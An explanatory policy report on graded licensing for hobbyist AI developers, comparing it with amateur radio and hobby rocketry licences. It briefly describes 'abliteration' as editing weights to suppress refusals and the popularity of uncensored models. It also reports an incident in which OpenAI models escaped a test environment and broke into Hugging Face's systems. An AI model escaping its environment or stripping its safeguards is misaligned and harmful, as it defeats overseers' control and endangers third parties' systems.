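# Graded licensing for individual and hobbyist AI model developers

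## What is graded licensing, and what do hobbyist AI developers do?

Graded licensing regulates a risky activity by allowing people to do more as they pass harder tests. In the European Union, for example, an A1 motorcycle licence covers machines of up to 125 cubic centimetres and 11 kilowatts, an A2 licence covers up to 35 kilowatts, and a full A licence has no power limit. Each step, with its own entry requirement and permissions, is a tier, and the value at which one tier ends and the next begins is a threshold. Similar systems allow amateur radio operators to use more frequencies and transmitting power, and hobby rocket fliers to use larger motors, as they move up.

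No comparable scheme covers hobbyist AI developers, who train or modify AI models without an employer or institution responsible for the work. Whether such a scheme could cover them depends a good deal on what they do. Few build a capable model from scratch. More often they modify a model that a company has published, sometimes using a single graphics card.

### Licence, registration, certification and liability

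A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be illegal without it. For example, someone who drives without ever having taken the test breaks the law, even if they drive well. Registration only requires people to give an authority their name and details, with no test or approval. In Great Britain, anyone who keeps even one hen must register it, but they don't have to show that they know anything about hens.

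Certification is proof of competence from an association or an examiner, and the law may or may not require it. Scuba divers carry cards from private training agencies. Most countries don't legally require the card, but dive shops usually refuse to take out customers without one. Liability after the fact requires no permission. A dog owner doesn't have to pass an exam, but pays if the dog bites someone. This works when the victim can find the owner and the owner can afford the damage. It works badly when the harm is more than one person could ever pay for, which is the usual reason for wanting a licence instead.

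A company that publishes a model usually attaches a "license", a set of copyright and use conditions. This report calls those conditions "model terms" and never uses "licence" to refer to them. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found explicit terms on 85 percent of the models, but an acceptable use policy on only 21 percent.

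Developers treat such licence terms loosely. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 320,065 links between models and the models derived from them. The terms changed in about 15 percent of cases, mostly from restrictive to permissive, and sometimes in apparent breach of the original conditions. They suggest that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. A public licence backed by fines might work better, since companies, as Chae and colleagues point out, often have no practical way to detect what others do with their models.

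### What a graded scheme needs

Any graded licensing scheme needs a measurable quantity that rises with the harm the activity can do. Engine power works fairly well for motorcycles because a more powerful motorcycle is harder to control and hits harder, and the vehicle's papers list its power. The licensing authority also needs a test that resembles the activity closely enough to show whether someone can do it safely. Finally, someone has to be able to detect people who skip the test, as a police officer can by stopping a rider and asking for a license. If nobody can check, the burden falls on the people honest enough to apply.

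### How people make and change models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. In pretraining, a developer starts with random numbers and feeds the program a large amount of text. The model predicts each next fragment, and the training software slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After billions of predictions, the developer has a general model, called a base model, that others can adapt.

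Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A full fine-tune adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory. Most hobbyists can avoid that with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA leaves each of the model's big tables of numbers, *W*, unchanged and adds a learned correction, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. For a correction of width 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. The result, called an adapter, is a small file that works only with its base model.

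Adapters have spread quickly among generative models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that only around half of the models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 image generator, used adapters. Derivatives of newer models such as Flux and Llama 3 overwhelmingly use them.

Some changes require no training at all:

- Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 28 billion parameters, which take up 56 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 14 gigabytes at four. The smaller version fits on a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory.
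- Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model by arithmetic on their parameters, in the simplest case by averaging them.
- "Abliteration", a hobbyist coinage, means finding the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of another. The answers alone can be enough, so the owner of the other model need not have published anything.

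An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also disclose the training data and code. Publication is hard to reverse because Hugging Face can delete a file from its own servers but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

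### What individuals do in 2026

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Laufer and colleagues had analysed 1.86 million the year before. In *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) cites Hugging Face figures showing that the total rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or by roughly 2,500 models a day.

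Much of this consists of variations on a few model families. Counts of derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family, show the scale, though they vary widely by source. Constellation Research cites Hugging Face's summer report for a count of 151,448, with 180 to 210 more added each day. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), puts the total above 170,000 by the end of November, and the daily rate accounts for the difference. Yet Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that the number was above 300,000. An authority that wanted to license derivatives would first have to decide what counts as one.

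These are repositories, not people, and many belong to companies. Hugging Face's spring report on open source (2026) gives a better idea of individuals' share. Developers with no affiliation accounted for 17 percent of downloads before 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. The individuals and small collectives among them mostly quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's base models. The site had 13 million users by then, but that figure includes company staff and people who only download.

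Most models that hobbyists publish are hardly used. In the summer figures, 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. The spring report put the little-used share at only about half, another sign that the estimates depend on the method. If harm rises with use, most hobbyist models do very little harm, and requiring a licence from everyone who uploads one would mainly burden people whose models hardly anyone runs. This reasoning has a gap, because someone intent on misuse needs only one copy of a model and doesn't have to upload anything.

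Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of one IBM model, granite-3.1, across five generations. A parent model's documentation is on average about twice as long as its child's, and around 30 percent of derivative models have documentation containing automatically generated text. Someone who fine-tunes the great-grandchild of an IBM model may therefore have only a vague idea of what went into it.

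Hobbyists can now afford to pretrain language models, at least small ones. *Build and Train a 25M Parameter LLM From Scratch on Your CPU* (Carnes, 2026) teaches beginners to pretrain and fine-tune a 25-million-parameter model on a laptop. Users of nanochat, a more ambitious free training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, compete to match GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. According to project documentation on Mintlify, this takes just under three hours on eight rented Nvidia H100 processors and costs about $72, or $20 at off-peak "spot" prices. A copy of the project's page on GitLink shows that a change of training data had cut the time to 2.02 hours by March 2026.

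Hobbyists who spend more can train a better model, though not a strong one. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an evening project that began on a gaming card and ended with 43 hours on eight rented B200 processors. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and scores 0.384 on CORE, an average over standard language tests, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2. Runs of this size use thousands of times less compute than the thresholds at which the main European and Californian rules on frontier models begin to apply.

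A model like that teaches the person who trains it, but it is much less capable than models the same person can download for free. Ifeng, citing Hugging Face's autumn figures, reports that the leading open models match the results of the best closed ones two to five months later on some benchmarks. The lag varies, and on a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. Still, a hobbyist who trains an adapter for a few dollars starts with nearly all of the base model's abilities, so the hobbyist's own spending is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

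Many uses are benign. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone. These projects come from small groups more than from lone amateurs, but a licence for developers without a large institution behind them could easily cover similar work.

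Other uses are harder to judge. Of the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in late October, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and two of those showed more than 1.7 million downloads each. Software agents also do a growing share of the work. According to ifeng, clients that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on the site in September 2026. An exam would test the human owner, who may have done little more than give the instruction.

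### Accident and misuse

Several kinds of harm might justify a licence. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites WormGPT, which criminals built on the open model GPT-J to write malware and phishing emails. Image models can produce sexual pictures of children or of real adults who never agreed to them. An agent, a model that acts on computers by itself, can also do damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that Brookings treats as inadvertent. This happened at a leading laboratory, so expertise does not rule out such accidents.

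An accident is harm that the developer did not intend and would have avoided with more skill or care. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without the developer noticing. A hobbyist may give an agent more access than it needs. Nobel and colleagues mention a widely used open training set in which an investigation found thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Anyone who downloaded it in good faith unknowingly had a serious problem. A course and an exam could plausibly reduce all of these accidents.

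A competence test may help prevent accidents, but it does little to stop deliberate misuse. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write phishing emails may know exactly how to do it, and would either pass the exam or not take it. Licensing can still help a little, because it puts a name on file and gives the authority a licence to revoke. But neither effect comes from the test, and both depend on catching people who train models without a licence.

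A careful developer can publish a model that someone else later uses maliciously. EleutherAI, then a volunteer collective, released GPT-J, and its members would have passed any reasonable licensing exam. The criminals behind WormGPT came later and needed only the published weights. The type of modification doesn't reveal its purpose either. According to Brookings, when Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in, the closed models they tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. The staff finished the investigation with a quantized open-weight model.

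## How did amateur radio come to have graded licences?

Amateur radio operators talk to one another over the air as a hobby, using transmitters they buy or build. In the United States they hold one of three classes of licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and each higher class opens more frequencies. Licensing began in 1912 to stop amateurs from drowning out ships' radio signals. Most of the grades came later and had little to do with interference.

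### The Radio Act of 1912

Before 1912, any American could transmit at any power on any wavelength. Receivers of the time separated neighbouring signals poorly, so one careless station could block many others. Early in 1912, the destroyer Terry called for help in a gale, and the Navy said that amateurs around New York transmitted over the message for more than an hour. Electrician and Mechanic's *Navy to War on Wireless Novices* (1912) quotes a Navy investigator who said that several amateurs answered requests to stop with "impudent replies". The storm disabled the ship's radio before the Navy could learn the ship's exact position. The investigator estimated that New York had about 500 amateurs, half of them able to transmit and most of them schoolboys.

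Some amateurs did worse than chatter thoughtlessly. *Ethereal Chaos*, a newspaper report from May 1912, mentions false messages that caused great confusion. But the Navy was campaigning for a federal licence, and amateurs were not the only offenders. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) describes a congressman's collection of cases in which government and commercial operators had also interfered with each other. According to Howeth, a Senate committee had approved the bill before the Titanic sank that April, contrary to a common story about the law's origin, although the disaster ensured that it passed.

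The Radio Act, which the U.S. Congress (1912) passed in August, required anyone sending radio signals across a state line to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Offenders risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of their equipment. Amateur stations had to use wavelengths of 200 metres or less and an input power of at most one kilowatt, or half a kilowatt within five nautical miles of a naval or military station.

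These limits matched the potential harm fairly closely. More power carries interference further, and the wavelength determines whose messages it disturbs. A station needed no licence if its signals stayed within its own state and did not interfere with reception from outside. But the 200-metre threshold became outdated. By 1923 amateurs were exchanging messages across the Atlantic on shorter waves, which engineers had thought were of little use over long distances.

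The Department of Commerce began issuing two grades of amateur licence that December, although the Act had not set up ranked classes. The grades mostly separated people by where they lived. First Grade applicants took a written exam and a Morse test in front of a government inspector. Second Grade applicants declared that they were competent but could not get to an inspector's office. A higher tier followed in 1923, giving extra privileges to amateurs who passed a harder exam and a Morse test at 20 words per minute.

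### Six classes, four of them equal

In 1951 the FCC reorganised amateur licences into six named classes. Novice was a one-year beginner's licence, and Technician was for people who wanted to experiment at very high frequencies. General was the standard licence, which required Morse at 13 words per minute, and Conditional was its equivalent for people who took the exam by mail. Advanced and Extra were the top two classes. The FCC planned to let only these two use voice on the main long-distance bands, but dropped the plan late in 1952.

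From February 1953 until November 1968, General, Conditional, Advanced and Extra licensees therefore had exactly the same privileges on the air, even though reaching Extra required two years in a lower class, another written exam and Morse at 20 words per minute.

The American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the main national association, wanted to change this. In early 1963 it asked in its magazine whether amateurs should have to show more technical skill to gain more operating privileges. The proposal became known as incentive licensing. *Incentive Licensing*, an article on the radio history site OneTubeRadio, links it to the alarm over American science that followed Sputnik.

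Electronics World's *New Incentive Regulations for Hams* (1967) sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters complained of "push-button operators" who bought ready-made equipment, and of amateurs who still tinkered with vacuum tubes while industry moved on to transistors. They also cited crowded bands and foreign amateurs' irritation with powerful American stations. They argued from skill and prestige more than from any evidence that General licensees caused more harm than Extra licensees.

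The FCC had no spare frequencies to offer as a reward, so it took some from the General class. In November 1968 it gave Extra licensees sole use of the lowest 25 kilohertz of four popular bands and reserved other segments for Advanced and Extra licensees to share. A second round followed a year later. Electronics World expected about 100,000 General licensees to lose half of their usable voice frequencies over the two rounds.

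Thousands of members resigned from the ARRL over the proposal, but two-thirds of the roughly 4,000 formal comments to the FCC supported some form of it. As a concession, the FCC let about 40,000 people with old Advanced licences keep that class, because they had passed a harder exam than most amateurs. It also dropped a plan to reserve part of the 144-megahertz band after amateurs argued that experimenters of every class needed it.

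The collapse that opponents predicted did not happen. They had expected the number of amateurs to fall from 200,000 to little more than 100,000, as beginners chose Citizens Band radio, which had no exam. Many amateurs studied and moved up, as the FCC had hoped, while some General licensees gave up the hobby. According to *Incentive Licensing*, some amateurs still resent the change more than half a century later. Much of the anger arose because people had to pass a new exam to get back frequencies they had already been using.

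### The end of the Morse test

The Morse test once had a clear safety purpose. The 1912 Act required every station to stop sending when it heard a distress signal, and an operator who couldn't read Morse might not recognise one. Over time the test became a way to separate classes of amateur. Until 1987, Technician and General applicants took the same written exam, and only the required Morse speed differed, at five words per minute for Technician and 13 for General.

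International rules required Morse for anyone operating below 30 megahertz, so the FCC could not abolish the test entirely. In 1991 it dropped the test for new Technicians but limited them to frequencies above 30 megahertz. In a much larger reform that took effect in April 2000, the FCC cut the number of licence classes open to new applicants from six to three, the written exams from five to three, and the Morse tests from three to one, at five words per minute (Federal Register, 2000).

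The FCC wanted to lower its costs and remove requirements that discouraged people from joining. ARRL's *FCC restructures* (1999) quotes the FCC's view that greater Morse proficiency was "not necessarily indicative" of a person's ability to contribute. The FCC took nothing away from existing licensees, perhaps because it remembered the 1960s. Novice and Advanced licensees could keep renewing, but the FCC issued no new licences in those classes.

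Governments dropped the international Morse requirement in 2003, and the FCC abolished its last Morse test in February 2007, arguing that the test might discourage amateurs from improving their technical skills. In the same order, the FCC gave all Technicians a few shortwave privileges without a further exam. The ARRL reported a surge in applications soon afterwards.

### The three American classes today

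Each class builds on the one below, so an Extra applicant must pass all three written exams. The first two require 26 correct answers out of 35 and the third requires 37 out of 50, about 74 percent in each case. The FCC set these pass marks in the 2000 reform, and they were still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Element standards*, a copy of the federal rule.

| Class | Additional exam | Frequencies | Usual maximum power |
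|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 questions, 26 to pass | All amateur bands above 30 MHz, and parts of four shortwave bands | 1,500 watts above 30 MHz, 200 watts on shortwave |
| General | 35 questions, 26 to pass | Parts of every amateur band, including over 83 percent of the shortwave frequencies | 1,500 watts |
| Extra | 50 questions, 37 to pass | All amateur frequencies | 1,500 watts |

Amateurs run the exams. Until 1984, FCC staff conducted most exams above the Novice level. Today at least three volunteer examiners, all licensed amateurs, must supervise each exam under a coordinating organisation recognised by the FCC. A General licensee can examine Technician applicants, but only an Extra licensee can examine applicants for the Extra class. The examiners may recover their expenses, and the FCC charges $35 for a ten-year licence. An applicant who has never operated a radio can qualify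 for the highest class in one day by passing exams with 120 questions in total.

The FCC's current rule, eCFR's *Preparing an examination*, requires examiners to draw each exam's questions from the pool for that exam. Coordinators must publish each pool in advance, and it must contain at least ten times as many questions as a single exam. The pools include the answers, so a candidate can memorise them without understanding much about radio.

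A candidate can pass the Technician exam without memorising the whole question pool. Someone who has memorised two-thirds of it will, on average, recognise about 23 of the 35 questions and guess three of the other 12 correctly, since each question has four possible answers. That makes 26, which is the pass mark. A candidate can miss nine questions, and only a few concern safety, so it is possible to get every safety question wrong and still pass.

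Defenders of the system usually reply that someone who has learned several hundred answers has at least come across the band limits, the duty to identify a station and the basic precautions. Publishing the pool also makes studying cheap and lets anyone spot a bad question. The effort the exam takes may put off people who would otherwise buy a transmitter on impulse.

This is a reasonable defence of a basic induction, but the FCC's rule requires a written exam to "prove that the examinee possesses the operational and technical qualifications" that a licensee needs. Amateurs have questioned the content of the exams as well as the format. The ARRL reported that, while the FCC was planning the 2000 reform, one of its officials told amateurs that many comments were complaints that the exams tested the wrong information. The official suggested that amateurs send better questions to the committee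 that wrote the question pool.

### Do the American classes follow the danger?

The main dangers of a transmitter are that it can block other communications and, at high power, expose people near the antenna to too much radio energy. Both dangers grow with power, but the American licence classes barely limit it. A Technician who has passed one 35-question exam can use 1,500 watts on most bands above 30 megahertz. The FCC's exposure limits are strictest between 30 and 300 megahertz, where the human body absorbs energy most readily, so beginners get full power in the range where they need to be most careful. The rules make licensees of every class responsible for keeping people's exposure within those limits.

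The step from Technician to General makes more sense as a precaution. Shortwave signals can reflect off the upper atmosphere and disturb stations on other continents, so it is reasonable to require more knowledge before letting someone transmit at high power on those frequencies.

The step from General to Extra is harder to justify as a way to prevent damage. An Extra licensee can transmit Morse at 14.010 megahertz, while a General licensee must stay above 14.025. Both can use 1,500 watts, and a signal does no more damage at the lower frequency. The FCC reserved that part of the band in 1968 to reward study, and the restriction still serves that purpose.

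When the FCC wants to prevent a particular kind of interference, it often applies the same limit to everyone. The rules published in 2000 restricted all amateurs near certain military sites, including those with an Extra licence, to 50 watts on the 70-centimetre band unless they had special permission. This closely resembles the half-kilowatt limit around naval stations in 1912.

### Britain's power limits

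In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom issues Foundation, Intermediate and Full licences, which differ mainly in the transmitting power they allow. Foundation licensees can use up to 25 watts in most of their bands, and Intermediate licensees up to 100. Full licensees can use up to 1,000 watts in bands where amateurs have primary status, and up to 400 in many others. These conditions date from 21 February 2024, according to the Radio Society of Great Britain's *Ofcom consultation decisions announced*. Before then, the main limits were 10, 50 and 400 watts.

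Power is a better measure of potential interference than an exam score. In open space, the distance at which a signal has a given strength grows with the square root of its power. Compared with a 25-watt signal, a 100-watt signal therefore reaches twice as far, and a 1,000-watt signal about six times as far. Power is still an incomplete measure, because the limits mostly apply to the transmitter, and a directional antenna can concentrate its power into a narrow beam.

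Ofcom raised the power limits to give amateurs more freedom and bring Britain closer to countries such as France and Italy, not because it had found a new way to calculate the danger. *Updating the amateur radio licensing framework* (2023) explains that Ofcom aims to impose only the restrictions needed to prevent harmful interference and meet its other duties. Ofcom reasoned that allowing Full licensees 1,000 watts was unlikely to disrupt other users, because amateurs in neighbouring countries already used similar or higher power.

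Of the 1,357 people and organisations that responded on this point, 82.4 percent agreed, which is not very surprising since many were amateurs who would benefit. Some objected that they could already reach the whole world with 50 watts. Others complained that people regularly broke the existing limits and that nobody enforced them. Ofcom replied that amateurs were free to use less power, and that it could revoke licences, impose fines or prosecute.

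The power limit for Foundation licences depended partly on which radios were on sale. Ofcom first proposed 20 watts, but many respondents said that most commercial radios had settings of 5, 25 or 50 watts. A 20-watt limit would have left many beginners using 5 watts. Ofcom did not believe the extra 5 watts would make harmful interference more likely, so it raised the limit to 25.

Ofcom relaxed other restrictions on beginners at the same time. Foundation licensees can now build their own transmitters and control a station over the internet. Some respondents thought beginners lacked the knowledge for remote control, but Ofcom noted that Foundation licensees had always been allowed to control a station over a radio link. People with no licence can also operate a station under a licensee's supervision, so they can practise before taking an exam.

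## How were the limits for hobby rockets set?

Hobby rocket fliers in the United States also move up in steps, from small motors to large ones. Two private clubs, the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) and the Tripoli Rocketry Association, test the fliers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts the rockets into classes and regulates their flights but doesn't test anyone. Like Britain's radio power limits, the steps mostly follow a physical quantity that rises with the damage a rocket can do. The exact thresholds depend less on physics, and many copy what fliers were already doing.

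### Total impulse and the letter classes

A motor's total impulse, measured in newton-seconds, is its average thrust multiplied by the time it burns. A motor that pushes with 100 newtons for two seconds has a total impulse of 200 newton-seconds, and so does one that pushes with 50 newtons for four seconds. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, total impulse is also the momentum the motor can give a rocket, so 200 newton-seconds would bring a two-kilogram rocket to about 100 metres per second.

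Fliers sort motors into letter classes, and each class has twice the upper limit of the one before. Class A ends at 2.5 newton-seconds, B at 5 and C at 10. Model rocket motors run from A to G, which ends at 160 newton-seconds, and high-power motors run from H to O, which ends at 40,960. With equal steps of 160, fliers would need more than 250 classes to cover the high-power range.

A motor's name usually gives its letter class and its average thrust in newtons. Tripoli Rocketry Association's *AeroTech N3120X Certification Letter* (2025) lists a total impulse of 10,329 newton-seconds for a commercial motor, so at its average thrust of 3,120 newtons it burns for about 3.3 seconds. Class N begins just above 10,240 newton-seconds, so this motor is less than 1 percent over the threshold. That small excess doubles the distance that the Tripoli Rocketry Association's safety code (2024) requires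 between people and the launch pad, from 500 feet to 1,000.

In its 2007 proposed rule, *Requirements for Amateur Rocket Activities*, the FAA described total impulse as a good measure of a rocket's size, power and performance. But it doesn't capture everything, since the same motor sends a light rocket much higher than a heavy one, and a metal rocket does more damage than a cardboard one when its parachute fails. The clubs therefore also treat a motor as high-power if its average thrust exceeds 80 newtons, it contains more than 125 grams of propellant, or its maker has added metal particles to produce sparks.

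### What each certification level demands

Level 1 covers H and I motors, up to 640 newton-seconds. The applicant must be at least 18, build a rocket, fly it and recover it in good enough condition to fly again. Under the National Association of Rocketry's *Level 1 HPR Certification Procedures*, two club members unrelated to the applicant normally inspect the rocket first and ask technical questions. They might ask where its centre of gravity is, because a rocket with its weight too far back can tumble. They must watch the flight in person, not on video.

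Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Level 1 Certification* lists reasons for the witness to fail a flight, including a burst motor, a tangled parachute or a landing faster than 35 feet per second. Witnesses may not add their own conditions, such as more flying experience. This makes the test fairer, but a witness with doubts about a candidate still has to pass them if the rocket comes down properly.

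Level 2 covers J, K and L motors, up to 5,120 newton-seconds, and adds a written test. The National Association of Rocketry's *Level 2 HPR Certification Procedures* requires 35 correct answers out of 40, with questions drawn from a published pool of 100. The pool is much smaller than the one for an American radio exam, so a candidate could memorise all of it in a few evenings. But the candidate then has to build and fly a rocket with a Level 2 motor, which tests practical skills that memorising answers doesn't teach, such as making sure the parachute opens.

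Level 3 covers everything above 5,120 newton-seconds, and at this level the clubs start checking at the design stage. Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Level 3 Certification Procedure* requires two experienced members to approve the design before the applicant starts building. The applicant then documents the work with drawings, a parts list, a wiring diagram and photographs. The rocket must carry two separate electronic devices to release the parachute, each with its own power source, so that one dead battery doesn't bring the rocket down at full speed. Finally, a reviewer watches the flight. NAR also reviews the design and construction, and asks for a log of at least three Level 2 flights.

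Early review makes sense for these rockets because a witness on the launch field can spot a loose fin but not a badly glued joint inside a finished body tube. The reviews take a lot of experts' time, but the clubs can manage this because few people get this far and the reviewers are volunteers.

The National Association of Rocketry's *High Power Rocketry Certifications* describes the certification programme as "not foolproof" and warns that one successful flight does not guarantee consistent safe performance. The clubs therefore also inspect rockets at their launches, whatever level the flier holds. At a Tripoli launch, a range safety officer can refuse any flight, and nobody else on the field can overrule that decision.

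### Federal law, fire code and club rules

A high-power flier has to follow three sets of rules, and only the clubs' rules contain the graded tests.

| Rule-maker | Legal force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Federal law | Notice to air traffic control; authorisation to fly in controlled airspace, near airports or at night; no flights into cloud; minimum distances from outsiders; an adult in charge; fire precautions |
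| National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) | Law where a state or local authority adopts its codes | Standards for making and testing motors, building rockets and running launch sites |
| NAR and Tripoli | Conditions for members and club launches | Three certification levels, inspection of rockets, limits on which motors people may fly |

The closest the federal rule comes to a test is requiring someone aged 18 or over to take charge of safety and approve each launch. The National Association of Rocketry's *Understanding FAA Regulations* lists no test that this person must pass. The levels are certification, not a licence, in the terms used earlier for AI developers, although the fire code can give them legal weight. NFPA 1127, the code for high-power rocketry, requires range safety officers to hold a high-power certification.

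The FAA and the hobby clubs define high-power rockets differently. The FAA defines its lowest class, model rockets, by weight and materials, while the clubs mainly use total impulse. A light cardboard rocket with a small H motor can therefore count as a model rocket under FAA rules, which require no notice of the flight, and as a high-power rocket under Tripoli's, which require a Level 1 certificate.

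### How the FAA chose its classes

In 1988 federal regulators exempted amateur rockets from the licence that other private space launches need. The FAA's *Supplemental Application Guidance for Unguided Suborbital Launch Vehicles (USLVs)* sets out the conditions. The rocket had to fly from a private site, have a total impulse of no more than 200,000 pound-seconds (889,600 newton-seconds), and burn for less than 15 seconds. Its weight divided by its frontal area also had to be below 12 pounds per square inch.

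By 2007 the FAA had concluded that the 15-second limit was making some rockets more dangerous. Fliers who wanted maximum performance without needing a licence designed motors that produced more thrust for a shorter time. The higher acceleration put more stress on the rockets and made failures more common. Burn time had also become a poor measure of a rocket's energy. When amateurs used similar solid propellants, similar burn times usually meant similar amounts of fuel. This did not hold for liquid-fuelled engines, because their operators can throttle them.

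The weight-to-area limit had problems too. A rocket could meet it and still hit the ground hard enough to be dangerous, and the formula ignored the shape of the nose, which affects how quickly air slows the rocket. The FAA proposed to replace both limits with a maximum altitude of 150 kilometres, to keep the rockets away from orbiting spacecraft. The space shuttle had never orbited below 226 kilometres, and the FAA counted only about 9 to 11 active satellites that dipped below 150.

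The FAA also proposed four classes, two for model rockets and two for larger ones. It received comments from 33 organisations and individuals, mostly people in the hobby. The final rule, the FAA's *Requirements for Amateur Rocket Activities* (2008), has three classes. Those definitions were still in force in June 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2008).

The two proposed model-rocket classes both allowed up to 125 grams of propellant and differed only in their limits on total weight, which were 454 and 1,500 grams. NAR argued for a single class because its computer simulations showed that the heavier models flew lower and slower. The FAA found in its own analysis that the heavier models could do more damage to people and property. It still merged the classes, because neither kind of rocket could affect air traffic if people followed the rules, and local ordinances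 already covered reckless use on the ground.

The merger simplified the rules, but a rocket's class doesn't reflect its overall danger. A 1,500-gram rocket is in the same class as a 454-gram one, though it could do much more harm if it fell on someone. The FAA relied on local ordinances to address that risk, even though it considered protecting outsiders and their property its main responsibility.

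For high-power rockets, the FAA first proposed a limit of 163,840 newton-seconds, the top of class Q. It reasoned that rockets up to this size had not needed extensive analysis to fly safely. Several commenters asked for 40,960 newton-seconds, the top of class O, even though this would put some amateur rockets into a stricter regulatory category. The FAA agreed, mainly because Tripoli's safety code and NFPA 1127 already stopped at class O, and most amateur flights stayed below that limit.

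The commenters also pointed out that a rocket with a motor above class O could climb past 25,000 feet, where they thought closer review was appropriate. A light, slender rocket can reach the same height on a smaller motor, though, so this isn't really a reason to draw the line at class O in particular. The FAA had a good practical reason to copy the existing limit, because fliers and clubs already knew and used it. But the FAA cut its ceiling by three-quarters without any new finding that rockets between the two figures were more dangerous than it had thought.

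The overall cap for amateur rockets stayed at 889,600 newton-seconds. A Californian club pointed out that this fell in the middle of class T and asked the FAA to raise it to 1,310,720, the top of the class. The FAA refused because it considered the existing figure a reasonable boundary, and it had noted in its proposal that the limit had worked for more than 18 years. The cap equals 200,000 pound-seconds, so it was probably chosen as a round number rather than calculated from risk.

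Physics helped the FAA choose what to measure, but it rarely gave an exact number. The FAA took its numbers from the clubs, the fire code and its own older rules. People had flown under those limits for years and could say how well they worked, which made the choice less arbitrary. An authority setting tiers for hobbyist AI developers would have no comparable code to copy.

Some of the rules use a sliding scale instead of steps. A high-power rocket must stay at least 1,500 feet from people not involved in the launch, or a quarter of its expected maximum altitude if that is greater. A rocket expected to reach 10,000 feet therefore needs 2,500 feet of clearance. Because the distance grows with altitude, nobody gains much by staying just under a threshold. The FAA derived these distances from the site sizes in NFPA 1127 by assuming that the launch pad was in the middle of the site.

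The FAA also had to drop a plan to collect details of every rocket before a launch that needed its authorisation. One flier estimated that he might bring ten rockets to a weekend event, each with ten possible motors and about ten launch and recovery arrangements. He would have 1,000 combinations to report, and 100 such fliers could produce 100,000 pages of paperwork, in triplicate. The FAA let clubs keep filing one application a year, stating the largest rockets and greatest heights they expected.

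### The 62.5-gram dispute

A different agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), regulated the propellant inside the motors. Most high-power motors burn ammonium perchlorate composite propellant (APCP), in which a synthetic rubber binds the oxidiser and fuel into a solid. The ATF listed APCP as an explosive in 1971. Anyone who bought an explosive needed a federal permit and had to store it securely, keep records and accept inspections.

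ATF exempted motors with up to 62.5 grams of propellant. ATF's *Commerce in Explosives* (2006) traces this limit to an exemption for toys. In 1981 the agency adopted transport rules that exempted toy propellant devices with a "small charge", which it decided meant at most 62.5 grams. It accidentally deleted the exemption while updating its regulations in the late 1990s, but continued to apply it. A gram of APCP typically gives about two newton-seconds of impulse, so the limit fell somewhere in class G, below the clubs' threshold for high-power rockets.

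ATF defended the figure largely by pointing to its own workload. About 1.5 million people bought small rocket motors in 2004, from roughly 10,000 shops, while ATF had about 8,000 permit holders and 4,000 licensed businesses at the time. Requiring permits for small motors would have meant running background checks on hobbyists who, by ATF's own account, posed a relatively small danger. This is an honest reason for having a threshold, but it does not explain why the number should be 62.5 and not 50 or 100.

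NAR and Tripoli sued ATF in February 2000. They challenged the limit, but their main argument was that APCP was not legally an explosive. The law defined an explosive as something whose main or common purpose is to "function by explosion", and the clubs argued that APCP simply burns. ATF replied that APCP deflagrates, meaning that it burns very fast without detonating as dynamite does. District judge Walton (2004) accepted ATF's view and deferred to its expertise in *Tripoli Rocketry Ass'n v. United States Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms*, the first ruling on this question. Walton ruled against ATF on a separate exemption because the agency had not given the public a chance to comment.

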